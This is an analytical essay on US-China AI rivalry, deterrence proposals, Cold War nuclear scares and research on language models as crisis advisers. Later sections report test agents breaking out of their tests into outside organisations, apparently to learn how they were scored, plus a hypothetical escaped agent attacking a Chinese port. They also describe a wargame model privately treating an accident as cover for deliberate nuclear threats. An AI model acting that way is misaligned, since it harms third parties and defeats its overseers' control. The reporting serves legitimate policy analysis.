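In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed that states deter each other by threatening sabotage. They expected that great powers would fear for their survival if a rival developed superintelligence alone, and would use force to prevent it. According to Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the methods they had in mind ranged from cyberattacks on foreign AI data centres to physical strikes on the computing and energy infrastructure needed for training.

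They called this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argued that if every state knows its rivals would sabotage an attempt to dominate them, "no power dares attempt an outright grab for strategic monopoly". The idea appeals to frightened governments because it requires no treaty or trust, and a country that could reliably stop its rival from winning would have less need to race.

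Critics of the proposal doubt that the threat is believable. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, their assessment for RAND, that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also argue that neither is likely to have intelligence about the other's progress that is reliable enough to justify starting a war. One of the three restated these objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

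Covert sabotage is a poor way to deter a rival, even if, as supporters could argue, corrupting a training run would spare a state from having to destroy hundreds of buildings. Engineers whose model keeps failing may blame their own code, so their government may not know it was attacked unless the attacker admits it, and an admission makes retaliation harder to avoid.

The red line is also unclear. A bid for AI dominance would be harder to recognise than a nuclear attack because it would develop gradually, through larger data centres, more secrecy or closer ties between companies and the state. Executives in both countries already say that superintelligence is their goal, so a Chinese analyst who took them literally could conclude that the Americans had crossed the line years ago.

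Nobody knows how long an attack would delay a rival's programme. Destroying a data centre would not destroy copies of a model stored elsewhere or the knowledge of the people who built it. An attack might also convince the victim's government that the project was as important as the attacker feared. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein expanded a secret nuclear weapons programme.

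A state could easily attack ordinary AI projects by mistake. Suppose that 10 of 100 large AI projects are bids for dominance, and that an intelligence agency correctly identifies 9 of them but also mistakes one in ten of the ordinary projects for a bid. It would flag 9 real bids and 9 ordinary projects, so if the state attacked every flagged project, half of its attacks would hit projects that threatened nobody. If real bids were rarer and the agency equally accurate, more than half would. The victims would know that their project was harmless and would have good reason to see the attack as unprovoked.

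Deterrence also requires both sides to believe in the danger. Delaney notes that many people in China doubt that large language models, the technology behind current chatbots, will lead to superintelligence. If the Chinese government shared these doubts, it would see no reason to threaten American data centres, so the United States would face no deterrent. China would also see American threats against its data centres as an attack on its economy.

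Preparing to carry out the threat would alarm the rival. To sabotage a data centre quickly, a state has to break into its network in advance, and a rival that finds the intrusion cannot tell whether it is meant only to stop a bid for superintelligence. The same access could shut down banks or hospitals that use the data centre. Jervis argued that the security dilemma is severe when the same arms serve both defence and attack, and this access would also be hidden.

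### The Manhattan trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accepted for the sake of argument that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the others. They concluded that the assumptions that justify a race also make it self-defeating.

The argument for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to protect their security. Katzke and Futerman point out that the first assumption is demanding. If AI improved military power only gradually, other countries could keep up, or step in before the leader had won. The advantage would have to come suddenly and undermine rivals' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

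If both assumptions are true, China will understand them as well as the United States does. It will see an American project as a threat to its existence and have a strong reason to attack before the project is finished. The United States could avoid this danger only if China did not realise what was at stake, if the project stayed secret, or if China expected to win the race itself. The first possibility contradicts the assumption that governments understand superintelligence. The second is unlikely because a project of the necessary size would probably be too large to hide. In the third case the race would be close, so the United States could not be sure of winning.

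Katzke and Futerman think a rival might expect to keep an attack on the American AI programme limited, even though the United States has nuclear weapons. The rival could use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope that Washington would not risk nuclear war over damaged data centres. Leaders may be readier to order such an attack because it seems less likely to provoke full retaliation. American advocates of AI superiority also give China a motive to attack. In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and spoke of an "eternal 1991", referring to the year when the Soviet Union collapsed and left the United States without an equal. Chinese leaders could find that alarming even if they saw the United States accurately.

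Katzke and Futerman add two dangers that would remain even if nobody attacked. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would threaten its own country if its developers lost control of it. A race would push them to finish the system before they knew how to control it. If the developers did keep control, the few people in charge would have enormous power at home, which Katzke and Futerman think would probably end liberal democracy in the United States.

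Supporters of racing might accept the risk of war because they think defeat would be worse, but this assumes that defeat is likely without racing. Katzke and Futerman think both countries could avoid defeat by agreeing not to build superintelligence. They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to race. The security seekers in Kydd's model have the same preferences.

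RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, published in June 2026, is less hopeful. It starts from a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. In that model the United States and China would achieve the highest economic growth by cooperating, but they end up sabotaging each other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or the possibility of striking first makes the outcome less stable.

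These models disagree mainly because they assume different payoffs. In Kydd's terms, a prisoner's dilemma describes two greedy states. Katzke and Futerman assume that states seek only security, which hawks in both capitals deny about the other side. In another RAND model, the choice to speed up depends on how leaders weigh the benefits of being first against dangers such as losing control of AI. A government cannot learn from either model which payoffs its rival actually has.

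The weakest part of *The Manhattan Trap* may be its claim that states could verify an agreement. Katzke and Futerman say a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and would not be part of the wider economy, so inspectors could monitor it. Vaynman and Volpe think inspectors could hardly tell military from civilian AI. Both views could be right if superintelligence required one gigantic project, but not if companies reached it by steadily improving commercial models, which is the route Chinese and American companies are currently taking.

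### Whether AI could overturn nuclear deterrence

Much of this reasoning depends on the idea that advanced AI could defeat a nuclear power. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagreed about how dangerous the race is. Fearon, whose theory explains why a coming shift in power can cause war, doubted that AI would produce such a shift.

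Fearon argues that even AGI would not give a country a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in one strike, or a perfect defence against the weapons that survived. The attacker could never fully test such a complicated plan in the real world. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. Even a country with a huge economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. He worries more that AI will help individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons, and help others undermine trust within societies.

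If Fearon is right, two of the four beliefs are wrong, because the rival's AI would not be decisive and an attack on it would still risk nuclear retaliation. His argument against a sudden, complete victory is strong, but a country might fear a rival gaining a smaller advantage. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who worry that AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers. Chinese strategists already fear that American non-nuclear weapons threaten their nuclear forces, so they might not share Fearon's confidence even if it is justified.

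The essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* describes this gap between what AI can do and what leaders believe it can do. Karl Mueller of RAND argues that peace depends on leaders' beliefs about the technology. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, warns that a state that thinks its deterrent is about to fail may feel an "imperative to strike first". A false belief could cause an attack as easily as a true one, so Fearon's argument can prevent a war only if Chinese and American leaders accept it.

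Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* makes a similar argument about ordinary warfare. Because militaries adapt to each other, even a perfect intelligence would have few chances of an easy victory, and AGI would not remove the reasons that decisive wins between great powers are hard to achieve. Policymakers who accept this have less reason for secrecy and haste.

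Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, thinks the danger is greatest before AGI, during a long period when neither side knows what the other has. She suggests that a faster and more open race could shorten this period and give both governments a shared understanding of the risks. Brundage replies that speed makes companies and countries cut corners on safety. Burdette and Demelash also find that expectations of rapid change are associated with a higher risk of attack, which counts against Kreps's suggestion. A fast but secretive race would be worst, and frightened governments tend to become more secretive.

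### What players do in crisis games

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND games in which players advised a simulated US national security adviser during a crisis over advanced AI. Players who believed that the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response. This fits Burdette and Demelash's conclusion about leaders, but it does not show that the belief made players more aggressive, because people who are already hawkish may be more likely to hold it.

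RAND has since developed Breakwater, a game specifically about attacks on AI programmes, which it introduced in *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (29 April 2026). The researchers want to know when competitors would use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival's progress, how beliefs about the speed of AI development affect their willingness to take risks, and what makes the competition more or less stable. They consider attacks meant to secure a lead and attacks meant to keep the other country from reaching AGI first. A greedy state might attack to secure a lead even if it felt perfectly safe, while fear could drive a state to attack to stop its rival from reaching AGI first.

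RAND calls its findings so far initial observations and hypotheses from early plays, so Breakwater cannot yet be used to estimate how likely an attack is. Games like this are better for finding out which beliefs push players towards force than for predicting what governments will do. To separate the effects of beliefs from those of personality, the researchers would have to randomly assign players different beliefs about AI and compare their choices, as Pomeroy did with beliefs about power.

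### Making an attack less attractive

Mueller describes three ways a government can avert an attack on its AI programme. It can make an attack less likely to succeed, for example by protecting data centres. It can threaten to retaliate, so that the rival expects an attack to bring it more harm. It can also make peace more rewarding through transparency or shared technology, which may persuade the rival that losing the race would be less terrible than it feared.

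The threat of punishment is a weak deterrent to sabotage because the victim may not be able to prove who did it. Leaders who expect to get away with a cyberattack or an assassination will accept the risk of retaliation, even if they would never dare launch a missile.

Mueller's protective measures include hiding facilities. Secret data centres are harder to attack, but a rival would probably take the secrecy as evidence of a bid for superintelligence, which could undo any attempt at reassurance.

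*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, without trying to win the race or slow it. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. A country that expected to withstand a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to attack first. Backup copies and spare computing capacity would also reduce what an attacker could gain, and they require no secrecy. But defences against AI-enabled weapons could alarm Beijing if they also threatened its nuclear deterrent, as a very good missile defence would.

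## Misread alerts, accidents and machine advice in a crisis

In a crisis, officials may have hours, rather than the usual weeks or months, to work out why a rival is moving its forces. A preparatory move often looks the same whether the rival wants to defend itself or to attack. A navy rehearsing an invasion of Taiwan loads the same ships it would use in a real one. An alert helps forces survive a surprise attack but also gets them ready to launch one. Drones spread along a coast could be watching for enemy ships or choosing which to hit.

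Tension alone can change what a military move seems to mean, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose an attack would always start with landing ships leaving port at night, and three in ten ordinary exercises start that way too. An analyst who thinks one exercise in 1,000 is cover for an attack should put the chance of an attack at about 0.3 percent after seeing the ships leave. During a Taiwan crisis, the same analyst might think one exercise in 20 is cover, and seeing the ships leave would then raise the estimate to about 15 percent.

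The analyst could check, perhaps by intercepting orders to the crews. Suppose the orders would look innocent in nine out of ten exercises, but in only one out of ten attacks. Innocent-looking orders would then bring the chance of an attack back down to about 2 percent. If there is no time to intercept them, the government has to decide what to do while its estimate is still 15 percent.

Faster weapons and software leave less time for checks like this. A commander who expects the rival's AI to find his mobile missile launchers within minutes will want to move or use them before the analysts have finished checking. But waiting can also be disastrous. Germany's surprise attack in 1941 caught the Soviet Union unprepared, and the men who commanded Soviet forces in the early 1980s had lived through it.

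### The Soviet search for signs of an attack

In two secret speeches in 1981, Yuri Andropov, head of the Soviet KGB, told its officers that their main objective was "not to miss" American preparations for a nuclear strike. The effort to detect such preparations became known as RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". The National Security Archive (2018), a Washington research group, released the texts of the speeches and commented that Andropov had no evidence that NATO intended such a strike.

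In February 1983 KGB headquarters sent its stations abroad a list of seven immediate and thirteen longer-term tasks. Officers had to find out how much blood Western blood banks held, where leaders would shelter in a war and what church leaders were doing. Later lists of things to watch for included full car parks at government buildings, officials suddenly leaving dinners, museums moving their collections and farmers slaughtering livestock in large numbers.

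The KGB chose these signs by imagining what would come before a war. Most of them also have innocent explanations, so officers who looked hard enough were bound to find some of the signs. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said that stations had to send Moscow alarming information even when they doubted it. In 1990 an independent board that advised the US president on intelligence described a cycle in which anxious leaders demanded more reports, and the reports made them more anxious.

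The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), doubts that this cycle was working by 1983. Using East German and Czechoslovak archives, he found that RYAN was still mainly a research project to have computers combine intelligence quickly enough to detect a surprise attack. Officials settled the final list of 292 indicators only in 1986. Many officials distrusted the idea. Markus Wolf, who ran East German foreign intelligence, thought it a waste of time, and a senior Soviet party official pointed out that American computers had mistaken geese and forest fires for Soviet missiles.

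Both accounts can be right, because KGB stations were already collecting signs by hand before the computer system was ready. Miles's evidence undermines the idea that Soviet leaders would have gone to war on the basis of a warning from RYAN.

### How close Able Archer came

US-Soviet relations were already very bad when NATO held its exercise Able Archer 83 from 7 to 11 November 1983. That spring the US Navy had sent 40 ships to simulate all-out war in the Pacific, and its aircraft had practised bombing a Soviet-held island. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. The United States was about to deploy new nuclear missiles in Europe.

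In Able Archer, NATO staffs rehearsed the decisions and messages that would take the alliance from conventional to nuclear war. The KGB's February instructions had warned that a real attack would probably be disguised as manoeuvres. The Soviet Union had itself used exercises as cover for moving troops into Czechoslovakia in 1968. Gordievsky later claimed that on 8 or 9 November Moscow sent a telegram suggesting that the countdown to nuclear war might have begun.

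The National Security Archive thinks the danger was serious. It cites Viktor Yesin, a retired Soviet missile general, who said that his forces went on combat alert and that the chief of the General Staff followed the exercise constantly. British and American intelligence reported that Soviet forces were moving nuclear weapons to their delivery units. On 19 November the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, wrote in the newspaper Pravda that NATO exercises were becoming hard to tell from preparations for aggression. The General Staff's confidential journal published an analysis with the same complaint the following February, which suggests that the complaint was not just propaganda.

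Miles argues that Soviet leaders never thought an attack was coming. East German officers knew the script of the exercise in advance and reported that it did not reflect NATO's view of the real situation. Their best spy at NATO headquarters saw no preparations for war. The Soviet military was listening to the system NATO would have used to release nuclear weapons and expected to recognise a real order. The Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to nuclear use, when frightened commanders would have been most worried. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, next met on 15 November and discussed domestic matters. No researcher has found Gordievsky's telegram.

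The two sides use some of the same evidence. In July 1981 Andropov told the head of East Germany's secret police that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one. Miles quotes this to show that Andropov was calm. The Archive calls the conversation ominous and includes his next sentence, "Maybe I am wrong," which Miles leaves out. Miles cites the memoirs of Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, as evidence that Soviet leaders did not expect a surprise attack. The Archive cites the same memoirs for Dobrynin's view that Andropov was probably the exception. Historians who have had decades to study the documents interpret them through what they already believe, much as officials do with evidence about a rival.

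Unredacted (2017), the Archive's blog, replied to another sceptic, Gordon Barrass, that many of the steps the Soviets took to ready their nuclear weapons were still blacked out in the 1990 American report. It also noted that British intelligence worried Margaret Thatcher enough for her to ask ministers how to remove the danger that the Soviet Union would misread Western intentions and overreact. Her reaction is better evidence of British fears than of Soviet actions.

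Soviet leaders do seem to have feared war in the early 1980s. There is very little evidence that they considered striking first that November, and the Archive itself says there is none of an imminent launch. Part of the reason may be that they could check whether an attack was coming, since they had watched similar exercises every year, had a spy inside NATO and knew what a real launch order would sound like. The Americans also helped. President Reagan and the Joint Chiefs of Staff stayed out of the exercise so that it would not look real, and when Soviet forces raised their alert, Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief in Europe, chose not to recommend that American forces do the same.

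A Chinese or American analyst would have fewer ways to check their interpretation of an unfamiliar drone swarm or a sudden network failure. The two countries also cannot count on talking in time, since each of General Milley's two calls to Beijing took eight days to arrange.

### When an accident looks like an attack

In September 1983, Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, but did not retaliate after a false warning of an American missile attack. Soviet officers were convinced that the airliner was a spy plane. American flights that spring had given them reason to expect a hostile aircraft, and Andropov had responded to those flights by ordering his forces to shoot down intruders. On 26 September, a Soviet satellite system reported a mass launch of American missiles, which left at most 25 minutes to respond. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, dismissed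 the alarm at once, and the General Staff in Moscow accepted his judgement.

Miles thinks the second case shows that Soviet commanders did not expect an attack. It may also show that it is useful to expect machines to fail. The warning system was only a year old, and Soviet officials already had doubts about such technology. If it had had a reputation for never being wrong, Petrov might have found the alarm much harder to dismiss. Chinese leaders had that kind of confidence in American technology in 1999, when they refused to believe that the Belgrade embassy bombing was an error.

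In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao argues that technical errors, false outputs and unexpected interactions between AI systems could be hard to tell from deliberate acts. When trust is low, she writes, "a failure may be perceived as intent". She adds that AI's speed will leave officials less time to find out whether an incident was deliberate. This is a warning, and she gives no examples of it happening. In her earlier paper on military AI, Xiao quotes the scholar Melanie Sisson as observing that there is no widely accepted way to estimate how likely an AI-powered military crisis is.

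However, AI systems have already broken into other organisations without anyone ordering them to. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) on hacking problems when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, but according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

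Anthropic also disclosed that July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly, according to Anadolu Agency. Some of the break-ins dated back to April. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

These cases show that a company may need a week or more to explain what its own system has done. They did not cause an international crisis, and the victims had no particular reason to suspect a foreign state. But if the victim had been a Chinese ministry during a confrontation over Taiwan, American officials could have sincerely denied responsibility and been wrong.

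### A Taiwan crisis, hour by hour

Suppose China is holding its largest military exercise yet around Taiwan, and American aircraft carriers are moving closer. An American company is testing an AI agent that looks for software flaws. The agent escapes from its test environment, enters the network of a freight company in Fujian, the Chinese province opposite Taiwan, and shuts down the software used to load ships. The freight company works mostly for exporters but also for the PLA.

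| Time | What happens | What Beijing sees | What Washington sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The agent stops loading at the port | An attack from an American data centre on a port the PLA is using | Nothing |
| 3 hours | The PLA disconnects some units from outside networks and moves missile launchers out of their bases | A precaution in case more attacks follow | Units going silent and spreading out, as they might before an invasion |
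| 6 hours | The United States raises its alert and sends bombers to Guam | Preparations to follow up the cyberattack | A precaution in case China invades |
| 8 hours | China accuses the United States, which denies any attack | The denial that any attacker would make | A false accusation that may be an excuse for war |

Each government is responding sensibly to what it can see, but each has one important fact wrong. Beijing thinks Washington ordered the attack, and Washington thinks nothing happened. Every later move then seems to confirm these beliefs, especially to Chinese officials who already believe the United States is trying to contain China and to Americans who already expect an invasion.

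The company has the best chance of stopping this early. If it logged everything the agent did and monitored the logs during the test, it could shut the agent down and tell the government within minutes, so that Washington could explain the incident before Beijing made an accusation.

Chinese investigators could look for evidence that does not fit a military plan. A planned attack would probably hit several ports at once, avoid civilian companies of no military value and come just before some other action. An agent that had accidentally got out of a test might also have broken into a Brazilian university and two American shops. The investigators would need a few hours to find this out, and someone would have to ask them to look for it, whereas the KGB told its officers to look for signs of an attack.

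Both militaries could also choose less alarming precautions. Disconnecting a network protects it without threatening anyone, whereas moving launchers and bombers protects them but also threatens the other side. If each government waited a few hours before doing anything the other would have to respond to, the investigators might finish in time. But commanders who fear losing their launchers in a first strike will not want to wait.

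Finally, Washington could answer the accusation by saying that it ordered no attack and is checking whether an American company was involved. That would be more useful than a flat denial, which would damage its credibility if the company later found traces of the agent. Washington might send this message through the AI-incident channel that the two governments agreed to in September 2026.

Beijing would still have reason to be suspicious, because a government that wanted to disable the port might blame a runaway agent. Records showing that the agent had also attacked American companies would be more convincing than the claim of an accident alone, particularly if firms in other countries confirmed that it had attacked them too. Some cases would remain ambiguous because many Chinese companies publish their models, so an attack using one might have nothing to do with China.

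### Language models as crisis advisers

Staff short of time may use large language models to summarise reports or suggest responses. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States and China, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A model could still influence the assessments and options that decision-makers receive.

In an early experiment in 2024, Rivera and colleagues put five models in charge of invented countries. Over 14 simulated days, the models chose from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to starting a war. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all five were prone to sudden escalation, occasionally to nuclear war, and Rivera's team found no pattern that would have predicted it.

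Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that offered no nuclear options. The models' choices could be more aggressive than the experts', and changed with how the researchers described the scenario. The models also did not meaningfully account for differences between opponents, which would be a serious weakness in an adviser meant to help a government understand its opponent. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies.

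In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London had three newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, play 21 games as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. In each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. They chose at the same time, so neither could see the other's action first.

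In 95 percent of the games, at least one player used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. The players never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent stepped back only 25 percent of the time.

Payne also built accidents into the game. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming more extreme than the player intended, and only that player knew it was an accident. Accidents happened in 86 percent of games. Payne chose the probabilities, so this figure doesn't estimate how often real accidents happen, but it does show how small risks add up. If each move has a 10 percent chance of going wrong, there is an 88 percent chance of at least one accident in 20 moves.

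All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice by accident. In one of the accidents, GPT-5.2 ordered strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the game turned them into a full nuclear attack. Players also tried to use their own accidents to their advantage. In one game, Claude reasoned privately that an accident was useful cover for deliberate nuclear threats, since the opponent would think both were part of one plan.

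Recognising a security dilemma did not reliably prevent escalation. In one game, Claude reasoned that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for a first strike, and stepped back. In another, it described a dangerous spiral but still launched a large nuclear attack, reasoning that backing down would encourage every rival.

GPT-5.2 changed most when the game had a deadline. Without one, it was restrained and lost every game against the other models. With one, it won 75 percent of its games, and its typical peak escalation rose from nuclear posturing to about the level of threatening all-out nuclear war. The deadline marked the point at which a losing player's defeat became final, so the result is closer to Fearon's argument about acting before power shifts. It does not show that models become more aggressive when they have less time to think. The scenarios with deadlines also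 differed in other ways.

The rules of Payne's game rewarded escalation. The player who chose the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a player who gained enough won, so refusing to make concessions was often good strategy. A real government that used nuclear weapons to gain ground would face consequences the game left out. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, but the rules could explain much of the same behaviour.

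### Whether models have their own images of countries

Payne's games can't show whether a model already treats China or the United States as hostile, because both countries were fictional and the instructions described each one to its opponent as an enemy. They portrayed one as ideologically driven and dangerously willing to take risks, and the other as an imperialist power determined to keep its global dominance.

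*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight American and Chinese models advise real governments on nuclear policy. The researchers, from the Washington think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios. They collected about 380,000 answers by changing which country the model advised, adding sentences to the scenarios and asking each question five times. In the 76 crisis scenarios, models could recommend doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons.

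The models recommended a nuclear threat or strike 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea, 20 percent when advising Pakistan and 10 percent when advising the United States, the lowest rate among the nine countries. China's rate was just below the United Kingdom's. Nearly all of these recommendations were threats, and every model recommended actual nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time.

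The models therefore treat countries differently, but Jensen and colleagues decline to call this bias. Pakistan's real policy threatens early use of nuclear weapons, so an adviser who ignored it would give poor advice. In a smaller follow-up test, a quarter of the answers given to China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. A model that took this promise at face value could mislead an American staff if China did not mean it, but ignoring the promise could make China seem more threatening than it is.

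The study also measured how models advise a country, not how they treat it as an opponent. To look for an enemy image, researchers would have to ask models to advise Washington in the same crisis, once against China and once against, say, India. They would also need to repeat the test in Chinese, since all the questions were in English. Jensen and colleagues cite an experiment in which some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when they reasoned in Japanese. They also cite an evaluation based on UN Security Council records, in which models generally favoured Western countries and disfavoured Russia.

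A developer's country did not predict how its model would behave. GLM and DeepSeek, which recommended nuclear threats most often, are both Chinese, but so is ERNIE, which chose nuclear options least often. Chinese staff would not necessarily get more aggressive advice from a Chinese model.

### What simulations can tell us about real staffs

Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so their study cannot show whether a model is more aggressive than the officers it might advise. Multiple-choice questions also leave out much of what advisers do. When the researchers added "none of the above" in a smaller test, models chose it in 12 of 64 crisis answers, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them. Payne acknowledges that his 21 games are too few to establish his smaller findings.

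No experiment described here tested whether a model's advice changes what a staff recommends, the question that matters most in a real crisis. Officers might ignore the advice, as many Soviet officials would have ignored RYAN, or they might trust it too much because it is fast and well written. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of officers the same intelligence about an ambiguous Chinese alert and letting only one group consult a model.

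The models' answers are also inconsistent, which is a reason for caution. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same crisis question five times, the five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time. On 24 percent of the crisis questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others, and for DeepSeek the figure was 42 percent. Two officers could ask the same model about the same Chinese alert and receive opposite advice, and an officer who already expected an attack could keep asking until an answer supported that view.

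## What could correct the misperceptions

Officers who expect an attack, and who keep consulting a model until it agrees with them, would do better to ask how their own side's moves look to the other side. In *How to Disrupt Feedback Loops of War in Beijing and Washington*, Jackson recommends that American officials make a habit of this. Before a move, they would ask how it will feed China's distorted view of American intentions. After an unwelcome Chinese move, they would ask how much of it was a response to something the United States did. Researchers have tested whether this kind of exercise makes people less hostile and found that it sometimes makes them more hostile.

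### Whether it helps to take the other side's view

In their 2024 study, Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran matching survey experiments in China and the United States. They prompted some participants to consider the other country's point of view, then compared the policies they favoured with those favoured by participants who were not prompted. The prompt significantly changed what participants wanted their government to do, but often towards escalation. It could backfire when people felt that the other country threatened their identity or goals.

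The effect of taking a rival's perspective depends on what people already believe about the rival. *Effort versus accuracy* (Landau-Wells, 2024) notes that the same action by the other country led some participants to escalate and others to hold back, depending on those beliefs. For example, two Americans might read that China has placed drones along the coast opposite Taiwan, and both might try to think like a Chinese commander. The first believes that China is frightened, so she pictures a commander watching American carriers approach, and she favours restraint. The second believes that China is greedy, so he pictures a commander picking targets, and he wants more missiles on Taiwan. Both have done what the researchers asked. The exercise makes people think harder about the rival, but they interpret its behaviour through the beliefs they already hold.

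Landau-Wells, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, also tested whether people who try to understand another person's fears get them right. She asked half of her 839 American participants why they found either climate change or illegal immigration dangerous, using nine kinds of possible harm. The other half guessed how people concerned about the issue would answer. Participants who thought the issue dangerous guessed better than chance. Those who did not were less likely than chance to guess within the range of real answers, although their wrong guesses were closer to the truth than random ones. Thinking first about the worried people's emotions made no difference.

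These participants lived in the same country as the people they were guessing about and had no territorial dispute with them. American officials who think their chip controls pose no danger to ordinary Chinese citizens are like the participants who saw no danger in climate change. They may sincerely try to understand Chinese fears and still get them wrong.

Other studies are somewhat more encouraging. Casler and Groves, in *Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes*, found that seeing an issue through another country's eyes raised Americans' support for international agreements, but that party loyalty undercut the effect. *Patriotism or Pressure* (2025), which has not been peer reviewed, reanalysed survey data from China and the United States and found that perspective-taking reduced support for escalation, though nationalism predicted hawkish views much more consistently. The findings may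 differ because researchers chose different participants and analyses, so perspective-taking can't be relied on to shift opinion in either direction.

Explaining the security dilemma to people doesn't seem to calm them. In parallel surveys in both countries in early 2020 and mid-2023, Bell and Quek reminded people of factors that scholars expect to soften the dilemma: observers can sometimes tell defensive arms from offensive ones, the two economies depend on each other, both countries have nuclear weapons, and each side's fear feeds the other's. The reminders did little to lower the sense of threat. Events may work better than arguments. More people in China called the United States a friend after the 2025 trade truce, though that comparison had weaknesses.

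### Asking instead of imagining

Abbe (2026), in *Perceiving a Competitor*, a study for the US Army War College, describes a "perspective paradox" in which competition makes it more important to read a rival correctly but also strengthens the biases that prevent this. When people already feel threatened, taking the adversary's perspective can worsen the security dilemma. Armies still have to predict what a rival will do, so they can't give up trying to see its view.

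Abbe reviews research on how culture affects judgement and reports that Western observers tend to project their own point of view onto others and to explain behaviour by fixed traits, while East Asian observers consider a wider range of influences. An American is therefore more likely to conclude that China builds drones because it is aggressive, and less likely to ask what China was responding to. But she also concludes that Chinese observers see the United States more negatively than Americans see China, so any such flexibility has not given them a kinder view of their rival. Differences between national averages also don't reliably predict how a particular general or minister will think.

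Her main proposal is "perspective seeking", which means going out to find information that could show one's assumptions to be wrong. The Soviet Union did this in 1983, when its allies obtained the script of Able Archer and had a spy at NATO headquarters. Abbe's five recommendations would make it a routine. She wants the United States to:

- teach officials the history and culture of its rivals
- recruit people who have grown up between two cultures or who tolerate uncertainty well
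- build checks into planning, such as imagining that a plan has failed and working out why
- slow decisions down and keep staff rested
- pay for language training and study abroad

The fourth would be the hardest to keep up in a crisis over Taiwan, when tired, hurried people are most likely to fall back on their image of the rival. Washington's record also gives reason to doubt that it would sustain the effort. C. Anthony Pfaff, who directs the War College's press, recalls in the study's foreword that the United States built up cultural expertise for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and then let it go, as it had after Korea and Vietnam. Travel between the two countries has also fallen since 2020, so fewer people on either side can check what they read against what they have seen.

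### Official talks on AI since 2024

The most direct way to learn how a rival sees things is to ask its officials. The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegation raised the dangers of advanced AI and China's misuse of it, and the Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. American participants have since said that the Chinese side saw the warnings as a ploy to hold China back.

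Anyone who believed that Washington wanted to contain China would naturally have read it that way. The United States led in AI and had cut off China's supply of advanced chips nineteen months earlier, and now it was telling China that the technology was too dangerous to rush. Dodge and Hochberg make the same inference about China when they treat its support for AI limits as a plan to slow the United States. However, the account from Geneva comes from only one of the two delegations, and Chinese officials who wanted the chip controls lifted had reason to sound suspicious in order to gain leverage.

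The Geneva talks had no second round before President Biden left office. In November 2024, however, he and Xi Jinping met in Lima, and both governments reported that the two leaders had affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was easy to make, because neither government had shown any wish to hand that decision to a machine. Still, it showed that the two governments could agree on a written statement about AI six months after Geneva.

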